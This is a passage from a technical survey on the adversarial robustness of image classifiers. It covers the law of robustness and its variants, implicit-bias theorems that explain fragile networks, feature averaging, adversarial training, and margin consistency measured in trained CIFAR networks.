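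Finally, the weights can't be larger than some fixed power of n and d. Without this limit, a single real parameter could select any one of an enormous number of functions. Bubeck and Sellke built a three-layer network with one such parameter. For some value of it, the network fits at least three quarters of the random labels, even when n is exponentially large in d. Its Lipschitz constant is at most of order d^1.5 however large n is, which violates the law. The activation function is so contrived that they could not write it down explicitly.

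### The proof in four steps

The argument is simplest when the labels are coin flips and the fit is exact.

1. Pick one function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing any data. By isoperimetry its outputs cluster around a single value, so it can't be +1 on many inputs and −1 on many others. At least one of the two outputs has a probability of no more than about exp(−d/L²).
2. Draw n inputs and flip a coin for each label. Each label appears on about half of the points, so a perfect fit requires the rare output about n/2 times. Ignoring constants, the probability of this is at most exp(−nd/L²).
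3. Repeat the argument for a list of N functions. The probability that at least one of them fits is at most N × exp(−nd/L²).
4. Replace the continuous range of weights by a fine grid. If the p weights are bounded, about exp(p) functions are enough to approximate the whole class, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The probability of a fit is then at most exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least of the order of √(nd/p).

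Bubeck and Sellke show that any function fitting the data approximately, with error below the noise level, must correlate with the noise in the labels. They then bound the probability of such a correlation.

The third step covers every function in the class, so the law holds however the network is trained. Even distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, improves the trade-off by at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the large network.

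### CIFAR-10 and the problem of dimension

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. For a network with 10 million parameters, the formula gives

√(50,000 × 3,072 ÷ 10,000,000) = √15.36 ≈ 3.9

on a scale where inputs have length 1 and labels are ±1. Four times as many parameters would halve this, and about 154 million would bring it down to 1.

The 3.9 is not a guarantee, because it depends heavily on the law's constants. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) writes out every constant, and for Gaussian inputs they reduce the 3.9 to less than 0.004. Any function that equals +1 at one point of a sphere of radius 1 and −1 at another has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, so the proven bound adds nothing for a network of this size. The useful part of the law is how the required number of parameters grows with the amount and dimension of the data.

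The right value of d is just as uncertain. Natural images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and Bubeck and Sellke hope the law holds with an effective dimension in place of the pixel count. With an effective dimension of 30, the CIFAR-10 figure drops from 3.9 to 0.39, and 10 million parameters would be more than enough.

They compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in a discussion they call highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 images, so an effective dimension between 15 and 150 puts nd between about 1 million and 10 million. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. These results fit the law better than the classical rule of one parameter per data point, but the tenfold range for the dimension makes the law easy to fit. The experiments also measured accuracy on new images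 under ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the law is about training error and an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count and concluded that a robust network might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The largest robustly trained ImageNet networks in 2021 had between 100 million and 1 billion, which suggested they were too small. But Bubeck and Sellke also mention a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, though they add that data confined to a smaller region behaves as if its dimension were higher, so 40 may be too low. With 14 million images, a dimension of 40 gives nd ≈ 560 million, a size that robustly trained networks had already reached. Until someone can measure the relevant dimension, we can't use the law to tell whether today's networks are large enough.

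### Versions with weaker assumptions

The factor d comes entirely from the isoperimetry assumption. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) allow any distribution of inputs within a bounded region, and their bound is only of order √(n/p). About n parameters might then be enough for a smooth fit. In the CIFAR-10 example, the bound falls from 3.9 to 0.07.

A second lower bound on steepness, of order n^(1/d), applies to models of any size. If a bounded region contains enough points, some of them will be close together with conflicting noisy labels, so every function that fits them has to be steep. This bound matters only when n is exponentially large in d. For 50,000 points, n^(1/d) is about 1.004 in 3,072 dimensions and 2.9 in 10.

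Peter's theorem lies between these cases. It assumes a condition weaker than isoperimetry, allowing heavier tails than a Gaussian's, and recovers the full √(nd/p) as long as p, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is no more than about 61 times n. Above that limit, the bound weakens to the order of n√d/p. The CIFAR-10 example exceeds the limit, with 200 parameters per image, and n√d/p is 0.28. Peter also constructs distributions for which this weakening is unavoidable when the model is large enough.

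*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) also removes the limit on the weights. It proves the original conjecture, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so each hidden neuron creates a kink along a flat surface in the input space. Kinks on different surfaces can't cancel, and a function with Lipschitz constant L can't change its slope by more than 2L at a kink. A network with a small Lipschitz constant is therefore equivalent to one with bounded weights, however large its actual weights are. The bound depends on the number of distinct kinks, so duplicate neurons don't count as extra capacity.

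### Classifiers and new data

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for classifiers because, like the logit margin, it depends on the scale of the logits. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) uses the average input margin instead. It assumes isoperimetry and some mild conditions on the decision regions, and considers classifiers whose training error is lower, by a fixed amount, than the best error that any classifier in the class achieves on new data. With high probability, the average input margin of such a classifier is at most of order √(p/nd), as long as this bound is not too small. If p is close to n, the margin can be no larger than about 1/√d, and keeping it constant as d grows requires about nd parameters.

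In this theorem, p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class, which must be finite. This condition still allows networks with 32-bit weights, for which p is at most about 22 times the number of weights.

For weights that vary continuously, von Berg and colleagues bound a different quantity, the average logit margin divided by the Lipschitz constant of the scores. This ratio can't exceed the average input margin, but it can be much smaller, so an upper bound on the ratio doesn't rule out a large input margin.

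Robust generalization concerns whether a network that withstands attacks on its training data also withstands them on new data. Bubeck and Sellke called its connection to the law a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, start from a simple inequality. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, an attacker with budget ε can move its output by at most Lε, so

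training error under attack ≤ (√(clean training error) + Lε)²

On new data, the squared error is at least the variance of the noise, with or without an attack. Suppose this variance is 0.25, the clean training error is 0.04 and Lε is 0.1. The training error under attack is then at most (√0.04 + 0.1)² = 0.09, while the error on new data is at least 0.25. A function that has memorized noise can be smooth and look robust on its training data, yet do much worse on new data.

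This gap lets More and colleagues derive lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant. When they consider all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound is of order n^(1/d), as in Wu and colleagues' second theorem. When they consider only functions with small error under attack, the bound also depends on the perturbation budget. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so the results do not show that larger networks generalize more robustly.

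### Depth in the best possible network

Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, proved a version in which depth has a large effect. They limit the weights that feed into each neuron, so that their absolute values add up to at most B. Any network with D layers that nearly fits n randomly labelled points then has a Lipschitz constant of at least

c√n ÷ (2B)^D

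where c is about 0.007. If B is more than ½, each extra layer lowers this bound by a constant factor, and a constant Lipschitz constant requires a depth that grows at least as the logarithm of n.

Bubeck and Sellke found that depth matters much less. Their general theorem for deep networks gives a bound of order √(nd/(Dp)), where D is the depth. The bound barely depends on D if the product of the layers' norms, which limit how much each layer can stretch its input, grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. They knew of no example in which the extra factor of D made a real difference.

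### Width, depth and starting weights in a typical network

In *Robustness in deep learning* (2022), Zhu, Liu and colleagues studied fully connected ReLU networks with random initial weights. Their main results concern lazy training, in which a very wide network fits its data while its weights hardly move from their starting values. The network then behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. The tool for analyzing this case is the neural tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at two inputs. It determines how much a small training step on one input changes the output for the other. In a wide enough network, the kernel stays nearly fixed during training, so training is equivalent to kernel regression, a well-understood method.

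Their measure of sensitivity is the average change in the output, to first order, when someone adds a random perturbation of limited ℓ2 size. They derived upper bounds on this average for a network with D layers of w neurons, d inputs and K outputs. The bounds, per unit of perturbation and without constants, depend on how large the starting weights are:

| Starting weights | Upper bound on average sensitivity | Effect of depth |
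|---|---|---|
| LeCun (variance 1/w in hidden layers) | [√(D³w/d) × e^(−w/D³) + √(K/d)] × (1/√2)^(D−2) | Falls exponentially |
| He (variance 2/w in hidden layers) | √(D³w/d) × e^(−w/D³) + √(K/d) | Rises polynomially |
| Neural tangent kernel version | √(D³w/K) × e^(−w/D³) + 1 | Rises polynomially |

As width increases, each bound rises, peaks at w = D³/2 and then falls to a level that no longer depends on width. For ten layers, the peak is at 500 neurons per layer. Networks trained on MNIST showed a similar rise and fall. Earlier upper bounds grew as √w, which some researchers took as evidence that width harms robustness, but an upper bound may grow only because it is loose.

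The benefit of depth under LeCun weights needs similar caution, because some of it may come only from the scale of the output. A ReLU layer removes about half of the signal's energy, and LeCun weights do not make up for the loss, so the signal shrinks by a factor of √2 at every layer. At the start of training, eight such layers make both the sensitivity and the logits 16 times smaller, so the input margin does not change. Zhu and colleagues do not divide by the logit margin, so their result does not account for this change in scale. They do point out that the shrinking signal makes deep networks with these weights hard to train.

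Lazy training also poorly describes networks whose weights change a great deal. Zhu and colleagues have a result for such networks, but only for those with two layers and very small starting weights. Their bound on sensitivity falls steadily with width but covers only the early part of training.

### Why the results on depth do not conflict

Husain and Balle's theorem seems to show that depth helps robustness, while Zhu and colleagues' bounds under He initialization suggest that depth hurts it. Both can be true because they describe different networks. Husain and Balle bound how smooth a network that fits the data can be, whether or not any training method would find it. Zhu and colleagues bound the average sensitivity of a network whose weights start at typical random values and stay close to them.

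In Husain and Balle's setting, each layer can multiply the Lipschitz constant by at most B, so a network with D layers can have a constant as large as B^D. With n = 50,000 and B = 2, and ignoring the constant c, going from three layers to four reduces the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant from 3.5 to 0.87 but raises the upper bound from 8 to 16. The deeper class contains both smoother and steeper networks, and which kind training produces depends on the starting weights and the implicit bias of gradient descent.

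The two results also measure sensitivity differently. The Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity in the worst direction, while Zhu and colleagues average over random directions, in which the effects of individual pixels mostly cancel. A network can therefore be insensitive to noise on average and still have a large Lipschitz constant.

### Random weights and input dimension

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, before training, the size of the gradient depends mainly on the number of input dimensions, d. The usual starting weights keep signals at about the same size from layer to layer, which makes each entry of the gradient about 1/√d. The gradient has d entries, so its ℓ1 norm is about √d. An ImageNet image of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image, so an attacker with the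 same ℓ∞ budget could move the output about seven times as far.

A similar estimate works for ℓ2 perturbations. In a ReLU network without biases, the output equals the inner product of the input and the gradient. If the weights are random and the layers are wide, the gradient points in an almost random direction relative to the input. The inner product of two such vectors is typically about 1/√d times the product of their lengths. Dividing the output by the length of the gradient, as in the first-order rule, gives

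distance to an output of zero ≈ length of the input ÷ √d

For a CIFAR-10 image, this distance is about 1.8% of the image's length. The estimate assumes that the gradient changes little over that distance, and it does not depend on width or depth. Training can completely change the result because it makes the gradient depend on the data.

### Size as a necessary condition

A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant can rule out a smooth fit by a small network, but it can't guarantee that a large network will be smooth, and some large networks aren't. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (2023) gives contrasting results for two kinds of model. Random-features models, which train only the last layer and leave the first at its random starting values, remain non-robust at any size. Models based on the neural tangent kernel reach the limit set by the universal law once they have about nd parameters,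 provided the activation function is even, meaning it gives the same output for z and −z.

A function can fit its training data smoothly and still lack robust accuracy on new data. To show that their law is nearly the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that stores all n training points and places a smooth bump of the right sign on each. It uses n(d + 1) parameters, fits every label and has a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d. But its output is zero at any point that is 1 or more away from every training point, and in high dimensions almost every new point drawn from the sphere is that far away. The function therefore has no useful accuracy on new data, even without an attack.

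The law does not rule out a small, robust network that avoids memorizing noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model.

The parameter count also can't explain why networks of the same size differ in robustness. For the same training data, the law sets essentially the same limit for the WideResNet-70-16 networks that rank fifth and forty-third on CIFAR-10.

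## Theorems on what gradient descent learns

Two networks of the same size can fit the same training data perfectly and still have very different input margins. Which one results from training depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent. For several simplified kinds of data, theorists have proved that standard training produces a fragile network even though a robust one of the same size would fit the data just as well.

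### A margin measured in weights

Most of these theorems concern gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The usual loss for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), where the label y is +1 or −1 and f(x) is the network's output. This loss never reaches zero, and once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit. Theorists therefore study the direction of the weights, meaning the weight vector divided by its norm.

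*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that when a linear classifier with output w·x is trained on linearly separable data, gradient flow converges to the direction of the shortest w that keeps y(w·x) at 1 or more for every training example x with label y. The ℓ2 distance from an image x to the decision boundary is |w·x| ÷ ‖w‖, so the shortest w also puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. For linear models, the implicit bias of gradient flow therefore favours robustness to ℓ2 perturbations.

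For networks with hidden layers, the corresponding problem is

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to y·f(x; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example

where θ lists all the weights and biases. The theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. A two-layer ReLU network is homogeneous, with a power of 2. If gradient flow brings the training loss of such a network low enough, the direction of θ converges to a stationary point of this problem, called a KKT point. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, but it may not be a minimum, even locally.

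The margin in this problem compares the network's outputs with the size of its parameters, whereas the input margin depends on how fast the outputs change with the pixels. The two margins agree in a linear model, because w is both the parameter vector and the gradient of the output with respect to the input, but they can conflict in a network with a hidden layer.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) give a small example in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. Each of its d training points lies on its own axis, √d from the origin. Half are labelled +1 and the rest −1. Two networks each have one ReLU neuron per training point. The neuron's weight vector points toward that training point, and the neuron adds to or subtracts from the output according to the point's label. Both networks output exactly +1 or −1 on every training point.

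| | Robust network | Fragile network |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the neuron for point xⱼ | 2(xⱼ·x)/d − 1 | (xⱼ·x)/d |
| Sum of squared parameters | 2d + 4 | d + 1 |
| Perturbation that changes the decision | at least √d/2 | 2√2 is enough |
| The same for d = 3,072 | at least 27.7 | 2.8 is enough |

The fragile network is better by the parameter-space measure because it produces the same outputs with about half the sum of squared parameters. It is fragile because every training point lies exactly on the threshold of all the other neurons. Moving a positive point slightly along every negative axis therefore switches on all the negative neurons at once. With d = 3,072, each of the 1,536 negative neurons lowers the output by 0.0013, but together they lower it by 2, from +1 to −1. In the robust network, the bias of −1 keeps these neurons off.

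### One perturbation for every image

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir turned this example into a theorem about training points that have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. A wide enough two-layer ReLU network can fit m such points and withstand perturbations of order √d, and no network could do much better because the points are at most 2√d apart. But if neither label is rare, then at every KKT point, whatever the network's width, a perturbation of order √(d/m) changes the decision on every training point. This perturbation is a multiple of the sum of all the training points, each multiplied by its label. Up to its sign, the same perturbation works on every training point and every network that gradient flow could converge to.

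The theorem covers only small datasets, with at most 1,024 training points when the points are orthogonal in 3,072 dimensions. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points and built the perturbation from the points whose outputs were within 10% of the smallest. These points made up at least 92% of the data, and the perturbation changed the decision on all of them while being much smaller than √d. The perturbation size required was almost the same for networks with between 100 and 8,000 neurons.

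*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to larger datasets and to new data. The inputs come from k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, so they are about √(2d) apart. Given at least k × (ln d)² training examples, or about 64 per cluster when d = 3,072, every KKT point classifies new data almost perfectly. But if each label belongs to a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the decision on almost every new input. A robust network also exists for this data. It has one neuron per cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off for the other clusters, and it withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

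The factor of √k follows from the first-order rule for the input margin. Near any input, the robust network responds only to the direction of one cluster. Its output is about ±2 and its gradient has length about 4/√d, so its input margin is of order √d. The trained network behaves more like a linear classifier that adds up all k cluster directions. Because these vectors are orthogonal and equally long, adding them makes the gradient √k times longer and the input margin √k times smaller.

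Since the theorem holds at any width, a network with far more parameters than the law of robustness requires can still be fragile. The data doesn't make fragility unavoidable either, because if the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is accurate and withstands perturbations of order √d.

### Sixteen subclasses

*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (Min and Vidal, 2024) provides the clearest case because it gives exact perturbation radii. The data has two classes, each made up of several subclasses, much as the class of even digits consists of 0s, 2s, 4s, 6s and 8s. The training labels give only the class. Across both classes there are K subclasses, whose centres have length 1 and are orthogonal, so any two centres are √2 apart. The data points cluster tightly around these centres.

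Let xₖ be the inner product of the input with the k-th centre. An input at the first centre then has x₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere. With K = 16 and eight subclasses per class, Min and Vidal's two classifiers are

averaging: ReLU(x₁ + … + x₈) − ReLU(x₉ + … + x₁₆)

subclass: [ReLU(x₁)³ + … + ReLU(x₈)³] − [ReLU(x₉)³ + … + ReLU(x₁₆)³]

The first network has one neuron per class, pointing along that class's average, and the second has a neuron for every subclass. Both classify clean data almost perfectly.

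Suppose the input is at the first centre, and the attacker lowers each of x₁ to x₈ and raises each of x₉ to x₁₆ by 1/16. This perturbation has length √(16 × (1/16)²) = 0.25. In the averaging classifier, the first sum falls from 1 to 0.5 and the second rises from 0 to 0.5, so they tie. Any larger step in this direction changes the decision. For K subclasses, the length needed to reach a tie is 1/√K, so the classifier becomes more fragile as the number of subclasses grows.

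The same perturbation barely affects the subclass classifier. The positive side is still (15/16)³ ≈ 0.82, and the negative side is only 8 × (1/16)³ ≈ 0.002, because cubing makes small values negligible. The attacker does best by moving the input halfway to a centre of the other class, so that x₁ = x₉ = 0.5. This takes a perturbation of length √(0.25 + 0.25) = √2/2 ≈ 0.71 for any number of subclasses.

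Having a neuron for each subclass isn't enough for robustness. If the subclass classifier used ReLUs without the cubes, an attacker could lower x₁ by 1/9, raise each of x₉ to x₁₆ by 1/9, and create a tie with a perturbation of length 0.33. The fragile network of Vardi and colleagues has the same flaw. A robust network also has to suppress weak signals. The negative biases do this in the construction of Frei and colleagues, and the cubes do it here.

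### Why ReLU neurons learn averages

Min and Vidal obtain the cubes by changing the activation function. A neuron with weights w outputs

ReLU(w·x)^p ÷ ‖w‖^(p−1)

which is an ordinary ReLU when p = 1. For an input of length 1, this equals the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power p − 1. In the example above, the direction of a class average has a cosine of 1/√8 with each of its eight subclass centres. When p = 3, a neuron pointing that way therefore gives only an eighth of the ReLU output, while a neuron pointing straight at a centre loses nothing on inputs there.

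The activation also changes where the neurons end up. When the starting weights are very small, training has two phases. First the neurons turn without growing much, and then they grow while keeping their directions. In the first phase, a neuron that adds to the positive class turns towards

the sum of yₖ × μₖ × p cos^(p−1)(μₖ, w), over the centres μₖ that activate the neuron

where yₖ is the label of the k-th subclass. Take a neuron whose cosines with two positive centres are 0.6 and 0.3. With an ordinary ReLU, both centres pull equally hard, which moves the neuron towards their average. With p = 3, the pulls are in the ratio 0.36 to 0.09, or 4 to 1, and the neuron turns towards the closer centre, whose pull then increases further.

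Min and Vidal proved part of this for a training set that consists only of the subclass centres. During the first phase, a ReLU neuron that comes close to the class average stays close to it. If p is 3 or more, a neuron that starts some distance from the average never gets close.

### From conjecture to proof

In 2024, the radii of 0.25 and 0.71 had been proved for two formulas, but it was still a conjecture that training arrives at those formulas. Min and Vidal tested the conjecture on ten subclasses in 1,000 dimensions, training networks of 2,000 neurons from tiny random weights. The ReLU networks came close to the averaging classifier, and the networks with p = 3 came close to the subclass classifier.

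Both halves of the conjecture now have proofs, in slightly different settings. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the ReLU half for ordinary gradient descent with small but finite steps. Their proof assumes that only the first layer is trained and that the number of dimensions grows at least as fast as the tenth power of the number of clusters. The second assumption is strong, but the effect also appeared in their simulation with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

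In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved the other half for every p greater than 2. Their proof uses gradient flow on squared loss with small starting weights, and assumes that no neuron starts almost equally close to two centres. Random starting weights violate this assumption in high dimensions, but in experiments they led to the same robust classifier.

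The 2025 paper also shows that √2/2 is the limit of robustness for any classifier on this data. If the two classes are equally common, perturbations of that length fool every classifier on at least half of the inputs. The classifier with the best possible clean accuracy, which roughly picks the nearest centre, comes close to this limit. Clean accuracy and robustness therefore don't conflict here, and the fragility of the ReLU network comes entirely from training. In an experiment with 20 clusters, two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks, a tanh network and a linear classifier all failed to reach this level of robustness, though a network with p = 3 nearly did. Small starting weights were also necessary, so the scale of the initialization can determine whether a given architecture produces a robust network or a fragile one.

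### Finer labels

Li, Pan and colleagues call the tendency to combine useful features into one average "feature averaging", and they propose finer labels as a remedy. They label each training example with its cluster and train a network by ordinary gradient descent to tell all k clusters apart. To get a two-class decision, they add up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtract those of the negative ones. They proved that each neuron then aligns with a single cluster. The resulting classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, while a network trained on two labels fails against perturbations of order √(d/k). The softmax function suppresses weak signals, so the network needs neither negative biases nor a special activation.

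Finer labels do not guarantee robustness. The same paper describes a network whose neuron for each cluster points in the direction of that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. Each cluster's own neuron gives it twice the score that the neurons for other clusters in its class do, so the network labels every cluster correctly, yet it is as fragile as the averaging classifier. With k labels, gradient descent avoids this solution and learns a robust network because of the same implicit bias that causes fragility with two labels.

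Training on finer labels also improved robustness on real images with a deeper network. Li and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, and another to separate even from odd MNIST digits. They compared each with a network of the same architecture trained on all ten labels, whose outputs they then reduced to two classes. The networks trained on ten labels had higher accuracy under PGD. This is good evidence that labels matter, because the architecture and images were the same. But PGD was the only attack, and the two kinds of training may produce logits of different scales, so gradient masking could account for some of the gap.

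### How adversarial training changes the features

Adversarial training leads to a different solution from standard training, even with the same data and architecture. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse how this happens in a model where each image is a set of patches. Every class has a robust feature, such as a cat's ears, that is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature, such as fur texture, that is weak but appears in many. Either feature alone is enough to classify clean images.

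The network is a two-layer convolutional one with a smoothed ReLU that is cubic for small inputs. Let A measure how strongly a neuron has learned the robust feature, and B how strongly it has learned the non-robust one. Early in standard training, each step increases them by about

A: c × A² × (sum of α³ over the robust patches)

B: c × B² × (sum of β³ over the non-robust patches)

where α and β are the strengths of the features in each patch and c is the same in both lines. Li and Li's simulation has one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 non-robust patches of strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. The growth depends on the square of the current value, which makes a small lead grow rapidly. If A and B start out equal, A has only about doubled by the time B takes off. The network then classifies its training data correctly, the gradient of the loss almost vanishes, and A stops growing.

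Li and Li proved that standard training of this network ends with almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. The perturbation that makes the network misclassify inputs replaces each non-robust feature with that of another class. Since this perturbation depends only on the data, it would also work on other networks that rely on the same features.

The simulation uses a perturbation budget of 1.2, which can erase a non-robust feature of strength 1 but only reduce a robust feature from 2 to 0.8. At the start of adversarial training, the weights are small, the one-step attack hardly changes the images, and B grows as before. As B grows, the attack gets stronger until it cancels the non-robust feature in the training images, and B stops growing. A keeps growing, though more slowly, because the sum for the robust patch falls from 8 to as little as 0.8³ ≈ 0.51. In the simulation,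 clean accuracy reached 100% while robust accuracy was still zero, and robust accuracy began to rise only after about 150 epochs.

Li and Li also tested the account on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They built a "non-robust" version of each dataset from images that reproduce the internal representations of a network with standard training, and a "robust" version from images that reproduce those of an adversarially trained network. New networks with standard training mostly learned the non-robust versions, and adversarial training shifted learning towards the robust ones. The test is partly circular because the two versions come from networks trained in the two ways being compared.

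The theorem predicts almost perfect robust accuracy on new data, but the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell far short of that. Adversarially trained networks also often suffer from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues. Li and Li's analysis covers only two-layer networks and one-step attacks. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to networks that learn from a robust teacher network, and explains how the teacher's outputs can lead the student to learn worse features.

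The theory of adversarial training is closer to practice for linear classifiers. When gradient descent trains them on images with ℓ∞ perturbations, their weights converge to the direction with the largest robust margin. An earlier proof of this required steps no larger than about e^(−√d), up to a constant in the exponent, where d is the input dimension. If that constant is 1, the limit for CIFAR-10 images is about 10⁻²⁴. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) extends the result to large steps and proves faster convergence.

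### Predictions for real networks

According to these theorems, making a network wider should not make it robust under standard training. This matches the experiments in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, where networks of every size had zero accuracy under PGD. The theorems also explain why one perturbation can fool a network on many images, and why it often fools other networks too.

The theorems also predict that robustness depends on how the labels group the data, which is more useful for comparing networks. The averaging classifier fails at a radius of 0.5 when a task has four hidden subclasses, and at 0.25 when it has sixteen. Merging classes should therefore make a network more fragile, as Li and colleagues found with CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The activation function should matter too, and Min and Vidal found that larger values of p made networks more robust at telling even from odd digits.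 But the neurons in those networks had not learned individual digits, so the reason must be at least partly different from the one in the theorem.

Depth is the largest gap between the theorems and real networks. The result about KKT points covers deep homogeneous networks, but the proofs of fragility cover only two-layer networks. Residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input, are generally not homogeneous, and Vardi described their implicit bias as poorly understood.

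Training time is another difficulty. Even for a linear classifier, the distance to the limiting direction generally shrinks only as 1/log T after T steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir had to raise the learning rate steadily to bring the loss below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than in ordinary training. The result of Li, Pan and colleagues avoids this problem because it applies after a finite number of steps.

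The theorems on clusters also assume unusually easy data, which a linear classifier can separate almost perfectly. Raw photographs are much harder to separate, but the features in the last layers of a trained network tend to form clusters, so the assumption is more plausible there. Li and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of a CIFAR-10 network. When they grouped the ten classes under two labels, the weights lined up about equally with all five original classes under their label. With ten labels, they lined up with one class each. This confirms that averaging can happen in the last layers of a deep network. How much it reduces the input margin depends on the earlier layers, which determine how far an attacker can move those features by changing pixels.

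## Margins, uncertainty and robustness measured in trained networks

An attacker changes pixels, but a network decides by comparing features in its last layer. The input margin is a distance to the decision boundary in pixels, while the logit margin roughly measures that distance in features. If the layers in between keep images in the same order, one pass through the network is enough to tell which images are closest to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues call such a network margin-consistent. For any two images A and B,

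input margin of A ≤ input margin of B exactly when logit margin of A ≤ logit margin of B

They tested how closely 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100, come to this ideal. Most of the networks came from RobustBench.

### Ranking images within one network

The group estimated input margins by running FAB on each test image with no limit on perturbation size. FAB gives only an upper bound on the margin, so they checked the estimates against AutoAttack. The share of correctly classified images with an estimated ℓ∞ input margin above 8/255 differed from AutoAttack's robust accuracy by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

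They then compared the two rankings of the 10,000 test images using Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that both margins put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the value expected by chance. For 30 of the 32 networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85. At 0.75, the margins agree on seven pairs out of eight. Results were similar for ImageNet networks and for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 attacks.

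Ngnawé and colleagues proved that the logit margin can separate vulnerable images from robust ones perfectly at every budget if and only if the network is margin-consistent, meaning that logit margins rank images in the same order as input margins. One misordered pair is enough to prevent perfect separation. Suppose image A has a smaller input margin than image B but a larger logit margin. At a budget between the two input margins, A is vulnerable and B is not, yet any logit threshold that flags A also flags B. Separation was imperfect in the 30 networks, where the threshold that caught 95% of the images vulnerable at 8/255 also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust ones.

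The theory of Cubuk and colleagues replaces each image's slope with an average. To first order, the input margin is the logit margin divided by the slope, so if slopes varied widely and independently of the logit margin, the two margins would rank images very differently. The high values of τ suggest that this doesn't happen in most adversarially trained networks, which makes the average a more reasonable approximation for them.

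A small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee margin consistency. Suppose the gap between the top two logits can change by at most 50 per unit of ℓ∞ perturbation. An image with an input margin of 0.02 then has a logit margin of at most 1, and one with an input margin of 0.06 has a logit margin of at most 3. But the first could have a logit margin of 0.9 and the second only 0.5, which reverses their order. The Lipschitz constant gives only an upper bound on the logit margin, so an image can be far from the boundary and still have nearly tied logits.

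Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency occurs when the layers before the last one multiply all small distances by about the same factor, at least in directions that cross the decision boundary. In support, they measured the distance between an image's features and those of its nearest adversarial example. This distance correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin.

### Two networks that break the pattern

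Two CIFAR-10 networks had τ values of only 0.28 and 0.43. For both, the threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged about 83% of the robust ones, so it was nearly useless.

Weak robustness does not explain these exceptions. The network with a τ of 0.43 had 63.9% robust accuracy, the third highest of the 19, while a CIFAR-100 network with only 19.0% had a τ of 0.83. Architecture doesn't explain the τ of 0.43 either, since the five other CIFAR-10 networks with the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture had τ values between 0.73 and 0.78.

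The problem arises before the last layer. The logit margin is exactly proportional to the distance from the boundary in feature space only if the last layer's weight vectors for the different classes are equally far apart. But when the group used the exact distance in feature space instead, τ rose only from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45. The earlier layers must therefore stretch distances by different amounts for different images. The features still contain much of the missing information. When the group trained a small extra network to predict input margins from the features of 5,000 images, its predictions raised τ to 0.57 and 0.62.

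Ngnawé and colleagues list the training methods of both exceptions, one from 2020 and one from 2023, among those designed to enlarge input margins directly, but they do not identify what causes the exceptions. Perhaps such training pushes the boundary away from some images without raising their logit margins to match. This is a guess based on only two networks. Testing it would require training one architecture with and without margin maximization and comparing τ.

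### Ranking one network against another

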